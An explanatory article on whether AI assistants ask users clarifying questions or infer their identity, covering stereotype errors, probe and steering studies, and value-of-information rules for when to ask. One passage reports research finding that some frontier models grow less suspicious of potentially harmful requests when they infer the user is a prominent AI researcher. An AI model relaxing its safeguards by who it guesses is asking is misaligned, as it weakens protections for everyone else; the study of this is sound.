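# Asking users about themselves instead of guessing who they are: clarifying questions in AI assistants

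## Two ways for an assistant to learn about its user

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini answer requests that people type or speak in ordinary language. The requests are often short, and many leave out facts about the person that the answer depends on. For example, if guests ask "What should I wear to a formal wedding?", one may need a dark suit and another a floor-length dress. The right choice also depends on the guest's budget, the dress code on the invitation, the season, the two families' customs and what the guest already owns, none of which is in the request.

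An assistant can learn about its user by asking or by guessing. A *clarifying question* asks the user, before or during a task, for information the assistant lacks. *Guessing*, or inference, means forming a belief about the user's traits from indirect signs such as a first name, a dialect or a hobby. Researchers use requests much like the wedding one to test whether a model has guessed. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) simulated conversations with three language models (the systems that underlie AI assistants), asked what to wear to a black tie wedding, and checked which gender, if any, the answers mentioned.

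### Five responses to a missing fact

Suppose the person asking about the wedding chatted earlier about designing clothes. An assistant that guesses may recommend a floor-length gown without revealing that it made an assumption about gender. Jin, Heil and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Personalization in Language Models*, proposed the term *implicit personalization* for a two-step process in which a model infers the user's background from the wording of a request and then fits the answer to that background. For example, the American spelling in "What color is a football?" points to the answer "brown", while a British writer, who would type "colour", probably means a black and white ball. Later work also includes other cues, such as the topics a user brings up. In this broader sense, implicit personalization means that a model changes its answer because of traits it has guessed, without being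 asked to and without saying so.

Adapting to users often benefits them. Jin and colleagues considered three cases and concluded that adapting to a user's culture helps the user, that giving students different help according to their social background is wrong, and that telling believers in misinformation what they like to hear pleases them but harms society.

A wrong guess can be hard to spot, though. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed or blurred details in research requests and gave them to deep research agents, which search the web over many steps and write long reports with citations. The reports met fewer of the original request's requirements. The agents had filled the gaps with assumptions learned in training, often without asking the user even when they had detected that information was missing. Yet for the two agents whose citations the researchers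 could check, the cited documents supported the claims about as well as before, so checking the citations would have revealed little of the problem.

An assistant can ask the user instead of guessing. Asking "Would you rather wear a suit or a dress, and does the invitation give a dress code?" gives the assistant two useful facts, but the user gets no advice in that turn. In *HumanAgencyBench*, a test of how well assistants support people's control over their own lives, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) treat asking as generally the better behaviour when crucial information is missing. They acknowledge that experienced users may know a request is ambiguous and still prefer the most useful answer the assistant can give in one turn.

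An assistant can avoid both guessing who the user is and delaying the answer with a question by giving everyone the same advice. It might tell every wedding guest to follow the dress code, choose something elegant and avoid white. Such generic advice can serve some people much worse than others, even though it looks neutral. For *Personalization Double Binds*, Wang, Beeghly and colleagues had people ask their own chatbot accounts standard questions in spring 2025 and send back the replies. ChatGPT included both Italian and Mexican among its five suggested cuisines for 378 of 387 participants. It suggested Ethiopian food to four participants and Vietnamese to one, although many users had said in a companion survey that they wanted this kind of recommendation tailored.

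The assistant can also cover several cases, with one paragraph for a guest who wants a suit and another for a guest who wants a dress. This works when there are only a few cases. *MTRAG-UN* (2026), a benchmark for conversations in which a model draws on a collection of documents, gives a rule of thumb for vague requests. If a request has two or three possible meanings, the model should list them with a short answer to each. If it has four to eight, the model should list them without answers. If it has more than the model can sensibly list, the model should ask directly what the user has in mind. All three replies end by asking the user for more information, so an assistant can cover several cases and ask a question in the same reply.

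The assistant can also state an assumption that the user can correct: "I'm assuming you want a suit and that the invitation says black tie. Tell me if either is wrong." The user gets specific advice at once and can see what it rests on. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) goes much further. It describes a dashboard beside the chat window that showed the chatbot's running estimate of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, each with a confidence percentage. The user could overrule any estimate and get a new answer. The 19 people who tried it, on a version of the now old Llama 2 model, mostly valued the control, but five of them were uncomfortable seeing what the system had inferred about them. Stating an assumption about someone's gender or income might upset them, which is unlikely with a dress code.

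OpenAI's rules for its own models allow any mixture of these. *SpecEval* (2025) reproduces the company's rule on clarifying questions, which permits a model to ask, to state or confirm an assumption, to answer the likeliest reading of the request, or to tell the user what further information would help. By default, the model should make an attempt and mention what would improve it, because trivial questions waste the user's time. A question becomes more appropriate as mistakes become more serious or harder to undo. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, gives the example of a user who wants help to "clean up my desktop" and loses all the files on it. Bad advice about a wedding outfit is much easier to correct, provided the guest notices the mistake before the wedding.

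### Group membership, needs and stereotypes

An assistant that decides to ask can ask an *identity question*, about the user's membership of a group defined by, for example, gender, race, age or diagnosis. It can also ask a *need question*, about a fact or preference that its answer depends on, such as a budget, an allergy or a preferred style. "Are you a man or a woman?" and "Would you rather wear a suit or a dress?" may lead to the same outfit, but the first does so only through a generalization about what men and women wear. A group membership that users tell the assistant about directly, unprompted or in reply to a question, is a *stated identity*.

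Much of what people leave out of their requests has nothing to do with identity. Wen and colleagues studied the logs of three junior researchers and compared their first requests with the versions they wrote after seeing an answer. In 176 pairs, the later version added information. It narrowed the scope (a period, place or population) in 45% of these pairs, used a more exact technical term in 37%, and added a preference about the answer, such as a comparison or a format, in 33%. Some pairs had more than one of these changes. Three people asking research questions are a narrow sample, and requests for personal advice surely look different, but the wedding guest's budget and dress code are the same kind of missing detail.

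Identity matters here mainly because of stereotypes, which Neplenbroek and colleagues define as overgeneralizations about a person's characteristics based on their demographic group. A *stereotype error* happens when an assistant treats a user as typical of a group and the result does not fit the user. The assistant may have assumed the wrong group, or the user may be an atypical member of the right one.

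In the dashboard study by Chen and colleagues, a man asked a chatbot for an outfit for a friend's birthday party. He had not mentioned his gender, but the chatbot had modelled him as a woman, so it suggested dresses. A woman in the same study wanted to know why the chatbot had not recommended hiking when she said she was a girl. In her case, the chatbot had the gender right but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

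An identity question about gender would have been enough for the man, because he would have welcomed stereotypical advice for men. It would not have helped the woman, who had already told the chatbot her gender. She needed the chatbot to ask what she enjoyed, or to stop drawing conclusions about exercise from gender.

Assistants also place users in the wrong group in ordinary use. Wang and colleagues found that ChatGPT recommended Grindr, a dating app used mainly by queer men, to 60 participants, only two of whom identified as queer men. The researchers could not tell what the chatbot had based the suggestion on. Generic answers would not satisfy everyone either. In the researchers' survey of 1,200 people, Black people and women wanted more tailoring to demographic group than White people and men did, but they also worried more about stereotyped replies. The researchers call this a double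 bind, because addressing one concern makes the other worse. Asking users what they need might avoid this problem, at least where the assistant can use a preference instead of the user's group.

### Grundy and LookOut

Long before language models, software designers had to choose between asking users about themselves and guessing. *User Modeling via Stereotypes* (Rich, 1979) opens with a person who walks into a library and asks for books about China. The person could be a child who has just seen a television programme, a student with a term paper, a tourist or a scholar who reads Chinese. The librarian can see roughly how old the visitor is, assumes a few things until shown otherwise, and asks about the rest. Elaine Rich, a computer scientist, built a program called Grundy to recommend novels as a librarian would.

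Grundy began by asking for the user's name. A first name such as "John" was enough to activate a stereotype labelled MAN. The program then asked for a few single words that described the user's most important characteristics, and each word it recognized could activate more stereotypes. Rich used "stereotype" to mean a set of predictions about a kind of person, each with a value and a confidence rating from 0 to 1,000. The sports-person stereotype, for instance, predicted a strong taste for thrills with a rating of 700 and a strong dislike of romance with a rating of 500. Where two stereotypes disagreed about a numerical trait, Grundy took an average weighted by the ratings. It then looked for the book that best matched the whole profile. Grundy thus combined asking with stereotyping, since it used the user's answers to choose which stereotypes to apply.

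In the paper's sample conversation, a user named John Greene includes "jewish" among the words he uses to describe himself. Grundy infers that he has liberal politics and an interest in religious ideas, and recommends a novel about a Catholic girl who nearly becomes a nun. When he turns it down, the program asks about its reasons for the choice one at a time, starting with the characters, the romance and the politics, and finally learns that he isn't interested in the relationship of man to God. His self-description was accurate, and Rich points out that the inference was reasonable on average, but he wasn't typical of the group.

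Rich gave two reasons for not simply asking users more questions. A full picture might take a great many questions, and people cannot always answer accurately, because they don't know the answers or don't want to discuss them. Psychologists had already found that people are poor at reporting their own mental processes and that they describe themselves differently depending on the company they are in. Some questions were also impractical for Grundy. A human librarian might ask which book the visitor last enjoyed, which is a need question or close to one, but Grundy would have needed data on far more books than it had to use the reply. Current language models can use such replies much more easily.

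Grundy's recommendations worked fairly well. In a test with 23 users, 102 of its 141 suggestions (72%) sounded good to the person, compared with 54 of 114 (47%) when it picked books at random. However, random choice is a weak baseline, and the comparison doesn't show how much the stereotypes added to what the users' own words would have achieved alone. The stereotypes were also sometimes wrong. Grundy used them to predict that ten users would care about the conflict between art and science, and nine did, but the tenth had no interest in it despite fitting three of the relevant stereotypes. Rich still thought individual models were worth the trouble. *Users are individuals* (Rich, 1983) later described how designers had traditionally built systems around one "canonical (or typical) user". Such a model is insufficient where people differ a great deal, and the generic answer to the wedding question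 has the same weakness.

In 1999, twenty years after Grundy, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research listed "poor guessing about the goals and needs of users" among the main faults of programs that act on a person's behalf. His paper, *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, dealt with interfaces in which the program and the user can each take the next step. Horvitz was concerned with what people were trying to do, not their gender or background. His test program, LookOut, read an incoming email, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting, and then did nothing, asked the user, or filled in an appointment.

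Several of the responses to the wedding question already appear in Horvitz's principles. A program should use dialogue to settle key uncertainties, but take into account the bother of needless questions. When it is unsure, it should do less, but do it correctly. For example, if LookOut could not find a definite day in a message, it opened the calendar at the most likely week. A program should also make poor guesses easy to correct, so LookOut left its draft appointment open for the user to edit.

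Language models have made the guesses harder to inspect. Grundy stored the reasons for each entry in its profile, so it could trace the bad recommendation back to an assumption about religion. Neplenbroek and colleagues describe current models as picking up users' characteristics unprompted and holding them in their internal activity, where users cannot look them up. How this affects people over months of use is largely unknown. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalization over time, instructed its models not to speculate about participants' attributes, so it left the effects of guessing to future research.

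Deciding whether assistants should ask more therefore requires evidence about three things: when a reply improves the answer enough to justify the question, how much time, effort, discomfort and loss of privacy replying involves for the user, and whether the assistant stops making stereotype errors once it has the reply. Grundy gives some reason to doubt that it does, since John Greene's own description of himself triggered the stereotype.

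## How language models guess who the user is, and where the guesses fail

Unlike Grundy, a language model has no stored list of stereotypes. It converts the conversation into long lists of numbers, called *activations*, passes them through a few dozen layers of calculation, and uses the last layer's output to compute how likely each possible next word is. When a user mentions miso soup, the activations change, and so do these probabilities. If words that fit a stereotype of Asian people become more likely, the user gets a stereotyped answer, even though the model's output has never included a guess about race.

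In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) traced how hints about a user affect the answers of five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They compared pairs of conversations that were alike except that in one the user dropped hints, such as a cultural reference, a food or a hobby. Each conversation ended with a request for five films. They measured how much the model's activations differed between the two conversations in each pair. The film lists tended to change more when this difference was larger, with a correlation of up to 0.87 (the maximum is 1). Hints associated with Black users and with children changed the recommendations of all five models, while hints associated with White users had no significant effect on any of them.

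Suppose a user mentions Kwanzaa, a holiday that many African Americans celebrate, and then gets a list of films with Black casts. The model may have guessed that the user is Black, or the topic alone may have made related films more likely. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment cannot separate these explanations. The difference matters for clarifying questions because a user's reply can correct a wrong guess about identity but may not change an association with a topic.

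### Linear probes and surprisal

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that reads a property, such as the user's presumed gender, from a model's activations. Researchers train it on conversations for which they know the right answer. For each group, the probe learns one weight for each number in the activations. To classify a new conversation, it multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the results and picks the group with the highest total. Such a simple calculation can only succeed if the activations already contain the information in an easily readable form.

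A probe's high score doesn't prove that a model has a picture of its user, because a classifier can score as high from the wording of the conversation alone. The probes behind the dashboard that showed chatbot users what the model had inferred about them scored between 0.91 and 0.98 out of 1. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested a classifier that used no language model and only counted words and short strings of letters. It scored between 0.92 and 0.98 on the same conversations. The dashboard's model may still have had a picture of its users.

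*Surprisal* measures how unexpected a word is to the model. It is the negative logarithm of the word's probability, so a word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of one quarter has 2 bits. To find the model's guess about a user, researchers add an unfinished sentence to the conversation, such as "I think the gender of this user is", and check which group's name has the lowest surprisal.

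Measuring surprisal requires no training, but one group always has the lowest surprisal, even when the model has no information about the user. In the experiment by Neplenbroek and colleagues, simulated users who revealed nothing about themselves talked to Llama 3.1 about neutral topics such as bread and watching movies. By the end, "female" had the lowest surprisal of the genders in 100% of conversations, "white" had the lowest of the races in 99.6%, and low income had lower surprisal than high income in 100%. The researchers' probes could also predict "no information", and mostly did so for gender, race and income in the same conversations. A single surprisal result is therefore weak evidence about a user, and the change in surprisal when the conversation changes matters more.

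### Simulated users who reveal nothing

Neplenbroek and colleagues built 14,000 conversations to test how stereotypical topics affect three open models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. Their simulated users came from 13 groups, defined by age (four groups), gender (three), race (four) and socioeconomic status (two). Each user gave a short introduction and then made six requests for advice, assembled from templates. A user might say miso soup was a favourite food and ask what else to try. The researchers collected 404 stereotypical foods, drinks, hobbies and character traits, mostly from social science articles. They found none for non-binary people, so no conversations contained non-binary stereotypes.

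| Introduction | Topics | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| No identity stated | Neutral | 250 |
| No identity stated | Stereotypical of one group | 3,000 |
| Identity stated | Neutral | 3,250 |
| Identity stated | Stereotypical of a different group | 7,500 |

When users had not said who they were, stereotypical topics changed the probes' predictions a lot in Gemma, less in Llama and hardly at all in OLMo. The next table shows how often the probes predicted each group at the end of the conversation, first with neutral topics and then with topics stereotypical of that group.

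| Predicted group | Gemma | Llama | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 7.4% → 98.8% | 0% → 24.6% | 0% → 0% |
| Hispanic | 0% → 89.0% | 0% → 53.8% | 0% → 5.4% |
| Female | 35.6% → 92.6% | 0.1% → 20.0% | 0% → 0% |
| Male | 60.6% → 71.9% | 0.3% → 10.9% | 1.5% → 10.5% |

Nothing in Gemma's conversations on neutral topics pointed to a gender, yet the probe classified the user as male or female in 96% of them, and as a child in all of them. The researchers trained the probes only on introductions but applied them after six further exchanges, so some predictions may be the probe's errors rather than the model's guesses. The rise from 7.4% to 98.8% is much better evidence than the 98.8% alone, because any general tendency of the probe to make such errors should affect neutral conversations too.

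### When topics clash with a stated identity

Stating an identity made the guesses more accurate, but the topics sometimes outweighed it. Llama's probes classified women as male in 0.4% of conversations about neutral topics and 38.6% of those about stereotypically male topics. They classified men as female in 28.6% of conversations about stereotypically female topics. Race was more stable in Llama. The probes matched a Black user's stated race at least 99% of the time, whatever the topics. White users were an exception, and the probes identified only 43.1% of them correctly after stereotypically Asian topics.

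The results were worse for Gemma. When Black users talked about stereotypically Hispanic topics, its probes predicted "Hispanic" in 74.2% of cases and "Black" in 23.9%. When non-binary users brought up stereotypically female interests, the probes classified them as women in 59.8% of cases and as non-binary in 37.1%. In OLMo, the probes often failed to recover the stated identity even when the topic didn't conflict with it. After neutral topics, they recovered a woman's stated gender in only 8.9% of cases. A wrong prediction can therefore mean either that a stereotype has displaced what the user said or that the model has lost that information.

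The users in these conversations volunteered their identity, but the same thing could presumably happen a few turns after a user answered an identity question. The experiment did not test need questions, so it can't show whether a stated preference for trousers would hold up better than a stated gender.

### What users can see of the guess

The researchers also asked the models direct questions that a user might ask, such as "What is my race?", but the answers revealed almost nothing about the models' guesses. When users had not stated an identity, no model named the stereotyped group in more than 2.4% of its answers at the end of the conversation. In the clash conversations, Llama correctly told 97.6% of the women who had discussed stereotypically male topics that they were women, although its probes placed 38.6% of these users in the male group. Users therefore can't rely on asking an assistant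 what it has assumed about them.

Indirect questions, which were requests that depended on the user's identity, such as for clothes for a black tie wedding or a story about attending a festival from "my culture", revealed more. After stereotypically Hispanic topics, Llama mentioned Hispanic identity in 34.3% of its answers to indirect questions about race, compared with none after neutral topics. For Asian identity, the share rose from about 2% to 25.8%. In the clash conversations about gender, Gemma named only the stereotyped gender in 7.8% to 26.3% of its indirect answers, depending on the combination.

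The internal and visible measures don't rank the models in the same order. Gemma's probes detected "Asian" in nearly every conversation with stereotypically Asian topics, but only 0.2% of its indirect answers named that group. The counting method may partly explain this gap. The researchers counted only explicit mentions of a group, which excluded answers that recommended a Lunar New Year festival to an Asian user, as well as Llama's tendency to reply in Spanish to Hispanic users. The counts therefore probably understate how common visible effects are, but a strong internal signal doesn't prove that the user got worse advice.

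### Attempts to stop the guessing

Researchers can also use a probe's weights to change what the model does, which is called *steering*. They multiply the weights for one group by a chosen factor and add the result to the activations in several layers while the model is writing its answer. Neplenbroek and colleagues used steering to push the models back towards the identity that users had stated. For Gemma, in conversations where men had discussed stereotypically female topics, steering raised the share of conversations in which "male" had the lowest surprisal from 51.2% to 100%, and the share of indirect answers that mentioned only that gender from 46.4% to 81.4%.

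According to the paper's summary, the stated group ranked first in more than 77% of conversations after steering, but the detailed results include lower figures. The share was about 69% for Hispanic users of Gemma after Asian or Black stereotypes, and 53% to 55% for non-binary users of Llama. Steering can also damage the text. When the researchers steered Gemma much harder towards "male", a story about the user's hobby turned into repetitions about a "successful son".

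Steering towards "no information" was meant to help users who had not stated any identity, but it largely failed. Llama's mentions of Hispanic identity in indirect answers rose from 34.3% to 42.0%, and OLMo's mentions of Black identity rose from 32.5% to 43.8%. However, Gemma mentioned the stereotyped gender less often, and Llama's mentions of adults fell from 15.6% to 11.2%. A plausible reason for the failure is that steering added a signal typical of an uninformative greeting but did not remove the effect of the six stereotypical topics.

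Yan and colleagues had more success reducing demographic signals in the model's activations. They averaged the activation differences caused by each type of hint to get a direction for race, gender or age, then reduced the activations along that direction. In Qwen3-8B, this cut the share of films associated with the hinted race by up to 12.8 percentage points. It often worked better than a prompt telling the model to ignore demographics, which on Mistral sometimes pushed the recommendations the wrong way. But the edit was hard to confine to one trait. Of 18 attempts, seven significantly reduced the targeted content, and only three of those left the content for the user's other trait unchanged. They also warn that removing age signals could deprive children of suitable film recommendations.

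Users of commercial assistants can't edit a model's activations, and the evidence on prompts gives them little reason to think that writing "don't make assumptions about me" will be enough.

### Names, dialect and political opinions

In *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) trained probes on prompts that stated a person's traits outright and found that the same probes could predict traits from names and occupations. They tested four open models, including two larger ones, GPT-OSS 20B and Magistral 24B. A user's name can also affect the answers they get. Pawar and colleagues (2025), as cited by Neplenbroek and colleagues, found that users with names common in some cultures encountered more stereotyping than others.

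Model responses to dialect could do much more harm than a poor film recommendation. Yan and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hofmann and colleagues, which found that dialect features alone led models to propose harsher sentences in hypothetical criminal cases and to match speakers with less prestigious jobs. Here too, asking a model about the user may not reveal what caused its response. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Tonneau and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to identify users' race from their names, dialect or past conversations. It mostly answered "White" unless the user had stated a race.

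When users state some of their political views, the assistant may guess the rest. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, gave ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, opinions on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination. One set was typical of US Republican voters and another of Democrats, but neither named a party. The researchers entered the opinions as custom instructions, which ChatGPT applies to every chat, or got it to save them in its memory. Then they opened new chats and asked about other subjects.

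When asked for three ways to improve the world, ChatGPT advised the Republican profile with custom instructions to secure borders and support church programmes. It advised the Democratic profile to expand education and act on climate change. The Republican profile had said nothing about immigration or religion, so ChatGPT filled in a typical set of conservative views. Its explanations of how climate change affects the world, however, were much alike for both profiles. The study used only eight questions and mostly one answer per profile and method, so chance may account for some of the differences. It also can't show how ChatGPT would treat someone with an unusual mix of opinions, who is the most likely to be stereotyped wrongly.

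### Real conversations and newer models

The simulated conversations were designed to isolate the effect of a cue, and they show that a model can keep relying on a stereotype even after users say who they are. But few people bring up six stereotypical interests in a row, so these conversations can't show how often that happens in ordinary use. Researchers would need data from real people for that, such as the replies Wang and colleagues collected from ChatGPT and Gemini accounts. The three models were also small and are now old.

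Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues tested some newer models on real conversations, including 8,011 by 1,500 people from 75 countries who had reported their own age, gender, ethnicity and other traits. Kimi K2.6, a much stronger model than those in the simulated study, did better than always choosing the most common answer for only two of seven traits, gender and English proficiency. For gender, it scored 58.6 out of 100, while always choosing the most common answer would have scored 49.8. For ethnicity, it scored 68.4, compared with 73.2 for the simple strategy.

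Results in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) help explain why guessing looked so much easier in simulations. The researchers trained probes on prompts with inserted cues, like those in the earlier experiment, and tested them on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 out of 1 on similar prompts, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations, where they had to predict the model's own multiple-choice answers about its user.

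Holmov and colleagues also found that these models assume by default, with low confidence, that the user is a European man with a middle income. One of the three models was Llama 3.1 8B, for which surprisal had favoured "female" and "low income" in every neutral conversation. The measurement method can evidently change who the default user appears to be, so a claim that a model "thinks" its users are men or women needs support from more than one method.

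Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues then tested whether the guesses affect the advice models give. They added questions about salaries, benefits, medical care, law and politics to the real conversations and gave them to three models, including Qwen3.6 27B. Where recommended salaries differed significantly between groups, the gap between the most distinct groups averaged $342 and never exceeded $883. But the salaries recommended in two individual conversations could differ by up to $20,000. On the yes-or-no questions, even the most distinct groups got different answers to at most two out of 50.

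The best predictor of the advice was the topic of the earlier conversation. Salary recommendations were higher for people who had talked about luxury travel and lower for those who had talked about looking for a job. Telling the models not to base advice on user characteristics helped only with the political questions. These findings are reassuring about demographic guessing in single conversations, but the questions were artificial additions, and an assistant that remembers months of chats has far more information to guess from.

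Some current models respond differently depending on who they think is asking. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, in *User awareness in frontier models*, studied models including Claude Sonnet 5, which may see a user's email address or recognize an author's style. When the models inferred that the user was a well-known AI researcher or worked for certain AI organizations, they could become less suspicious of potentially harmful requests and report less confidence about their own behaviour. The effects varied between models and individuals. Because they concern particular people and employers, they don't show that the same models stereotype women or Hispanic users.

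What users talk about can also lead to differences between groups, even when the model doesn't guess which group a user belongs to. In the real conversations, younger people talked more often about looking for work, which helps explain why they got slightly lower salary recommendations. An assistant could learn such a user's true age by asking and still recommend too little. Asking about experience or current pay would at least give it a better basis for the figure.

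## Deciding whether a question is worth asking

An assistant that asks about a user's experience before recommending a salary will usually give better advice, but the user has to stop and answer. Decision theorists worked out how to weigh this benefit against the burden of asking in the 1960s. Their *value of information* is the improvement a decision maker can expect from learning something before choosing. An assistant should ask a question only if the value of the information is greater than the burden of asking.

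### The rule and the wedding guest

Dong, Hu and colleagues wrote the rule out for language models in *Value of Information* (2026). The table explains the symbols using a simplified wedding question, in which the only choice is between a suit and a dress.

| Symbol | Meaning | Wedding example |
|---|---|---|
| θ | What the user wants | A suit or a dress |
| b(θ) | The probability the assistant gives to each possibility | 0.7 for a suit, 0.3 for a dress |
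| a | An answer the assistant could give | Advice on suits or on dresses |
| U(θ, a) | The value of answer a to a user who wants θ | 10 if it fits, 2 if it doesn't |
| q and y | A question and a possible reply | "Suit or dress?" and "Dress" |
| b_y | The assistant's probabilities after reply y | 1 for a dress, 0 for a suit |
| c | The cost of asking, in the same units as U | Time, effort, discomfort, lost privacy |

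The value of acting now is the expected value of the best available answer:

V(b) = the maximum over a of Σ b(θ) × U(θ, a)

To value a question, the assistant works out the best answer after each possible reply and weights the results by P(y), the probability of that reply:

V_after(q) = Σ P(y) × V(b_y)

The assistant should ask question q if V_after(q) − c > V(b), that is, if the question's value of information, V_after(q) − V(b), is greater than c.

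Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of the people who ask what to wear to a formal wedding want a suit and 30% want a dress, and that advice is worth 10 if it matches what they want and 2 if it doesn't. Recommending a suit yields 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6 on average, and recommending a dress yields 4.4, so an assistant that guesses should recommend a suit. An assistant that asks "Would you rather wear a suit or a dress?" can give everyone advice worth 10. If c is the burden of the question, asking yields 10 − c, which is better than guessing when c is below 2.4.

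The burden a question places on the user is much harder to estimate than the arithmetic suggests. Dong and colleagues applied the same penalty to every question and acknowledged that modelling the mental effort of answering is an open research problem. A fixed penalty also treats a question about the dress code and one about the user's income as equally unwelcome.

### Why a fixed confidence level is not enough

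How sure the assistant should be before it stops asking depends on how many points a mistake loses. A fixed threshold, such as 90%, is simpler but ignores this. If p is the probability of the likelier outfit and a wrong guess loses 8 points, guessing loses 8 × (1 − p) points on average. Asking is better when this is more than c, the points lost by asking. If c is 1, the assistant should ask unless it is at least 87.5% sure. If a mistake lost 80 points instead of 8, it should ask unless it is almost 99% sure.

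Horvitz used the same reasoning to decide when LookOut should act on an email. He plotted the expected values of acting and of doing nothing against the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. The two lines cross at a threshold he called p*, above which the program should act. The threshold depends on the four values he assigned to acting or not acting when the user did or didn't want help.

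Dong and colleagues tested the effect of stakes with two versions of the game 20 Questions. The model had to identify either an animal from a set of 100, for a reward of 1, or a patient's disease from a set of 15, for a reward of 10. Each question subtracted 0.05 from the reward in both games. In their example of the disease game, the value-of-information method kept asking questions for several rounds after a method with a fixed confidence threshold had stopped.

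The method did well when the penalty for each question was small and badly when it was large. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, now an old model, it scored 5.01 at a penalty of 0.05 per question, while the best alternative scored 3.65 even though the researchers had tuned it for that penalty. At 0.10 the method lost, 1.38 to 2.28. At 0.20 it scored −0.96, when never asking would have scored 0. If the model's probabilities had been right, the rule should not have done worse on average than never asking, because it allows a question only when the expected gain is positive, so faulty probabilities are a likely cause. Dong and colleagues found the models' estimates reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diseases.

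### Replies that the assistant misuses

The wedding calculation also assumes that the assistant makes perfect use of the reply. When c is zero, asking can't make an ideal decision maker's choices worse on average, since at worst the reply leaves the choice unchanged. This isn't guaranteed for a language model. If it acted correctly on the reply only 80% of the time, whichever outfit the user chose, asking would yield 8.4 − c and be better than guessing only when c was below 0.8. If it did so less than 70% of the time, guessing would be better even if c were zero.

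*CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026) measures a question's value to a particular model. It compares the model's average results across several runs with the question and several without it, all starting from the same point in a conversation. In the runs without it, the model can still ask its own questions later, so the measured value excludes information the model would have obtained anyway. The value can rise as training makes the model better at using replies, or fall as the model gets better at managing without them. A question about identity could have a negative value if the reply led the model to stereotype the user.

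### Corrections and answers that cover both cases

The calculation so far assumes that a wrong guess can't be corrected. In a chat, the user can often write back "I meant a dress" and get new advice. Suppose the time and annoyance of this correction reduce the value of the result by 3. The 30% who want a dress then end up with 7 instead of 2, and guessing yields 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 7 = 9.1. Asking is now better only when c is below 0.9. Guessing can be better even if a correction is more than three times as burdensome as a question, because everyone has to answer the question but only 30% need the correction.

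This depends on users noticing the mistake. If only half of those who want a dress write back, guessing yields 8.35 and the limit for asking rises to 1.65. Someone who wanted a dress will notice a suit at once, but a person whose salary recommendation is $500 too low has nothing to compare it with. Some mistakes, such as deleting the wrong files, can't be corrected even if the user notices them.

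The assistant could also describe both a suit and a dress. Suppose this longer answer is worth 8 to everyone, after allowing for the extra reading. It is better than asking whenever a question reduces the answer's value by more than 2. It is always better than a guess the user can't correct, but worse than one the user can easily correct.

### Who bears the errors

An average hides how the results differ between users. The next table assumes that a question costs 3.

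| Response | User wants a suit (70%) | User wants a dress (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend a suit, no correction | 10 | 2 | 7.6 |
| Ask | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Describe both | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Recommend a suit, correction costs 3 | 10 | 7 | 9.1 |

Without corrections, and if describing both is impractical, the assistant should guess under the rule, because guessing averages 7.6 and asking averages 7. But users who want a dress get 2 instead of 7, and this loss falls on the less typical users every time they ask for clothing advice. Guessing at random doesn't solve this. If the assistant recommended suits 70% of the time and dresses 30% of the time, users who wanted a dress would average 4.4, and the overall average would drop to 6.64.

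Park, Donahue and Raghavan, in *When to Ask a Question*, studied the problem with a mathematical model. In the model, users belong to two groups with opposite tastes on a number of yes-or-no matters, though individuals sometimes differ from their group. The assistant asks about some of these matters and guesses the rest. A user's score is the number of matters, minus one point for each question and one for each wrong guess.

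In the simplest case, there are three matters, 90% of users belong to the larger group, and everyone shares their group's taste. An assistant that asks nothing gives the majority 3 points and the minority 0, for an average of 2.7. Asking one question would reveal the user's group and give everyone 2 points, so an assistant that maximizes the average doesn't ask, and the minority gets nothing. With thirty matters, asking gives an average of 29 and not asking gives 27, because one reply reveals the user's taste on all thirty.

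There are arguments for and against having the rule take this into account. Asking everyone in the wedding example lowers the score by 3 points for 70% of users and raises it by 5 for the other 30%, so users lose more than they gain overall. Less typical users also have to answer the questions, and asking at every opportunity could make the assistant tedious for the people the policy is meant to help. But the average is a good guide only if each user's gains and losses even out over time. Here they don't, and the users who lose have no say in the policy. If the points measured the quality of medical advice, few people would accept a score of 2 for a predictable minority so that everyone else could skip a question.

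Park and colleagues account for this concern with a number, γ, that represents how much the designer dislikes inequality. The formula raises each user's score to the power 1 − γ, averages the results and divides by 1 − γ. At γ = 0, this is the ordinary average. As γ approaches 1, it ranks policies by the product of users' scores, which penalizes very low scores. By that measure, guessing in the wedding example is as good as giving everyone about 6.2, so asking is worthwhile if it lowers each score by up to about 3.8 points, instead of 2.4 under the ordinary average.

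They also applied the formula to real rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 5,000 people. The assistant had to work out which two kinds each person liked best, and each question counted as 0.3 of a wrong guess. The best number of questions was four for the ordinary average, nine at γ = 5 and all ten at γ = 10. But more concern for equality can also call for fewer questions. In their theoretical model, where a question counts as much as a mistake, the best number eventually falls to zero as γ increases, though in some cases it rises first.

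The rule can also count being stereotyped as a harm in itself. Let h be the added harm to a user who wanted a dress and got advice for men. Guessing then yields 7.6 − 0.3h, so asking is better when c is below 2.4 + 0.3h. If c is 3, for example, asking is better when h is greater than 2. If the user can correct a wrong guess, the limit on c becomes 0.9 + 0.3h, provided that getting the right outfit later doesn't make up for the offence. This approach usefully makes the designer state how bad the harm is, but it requires an estimate of h. A question can also offend people, which raises c.

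### Information gain

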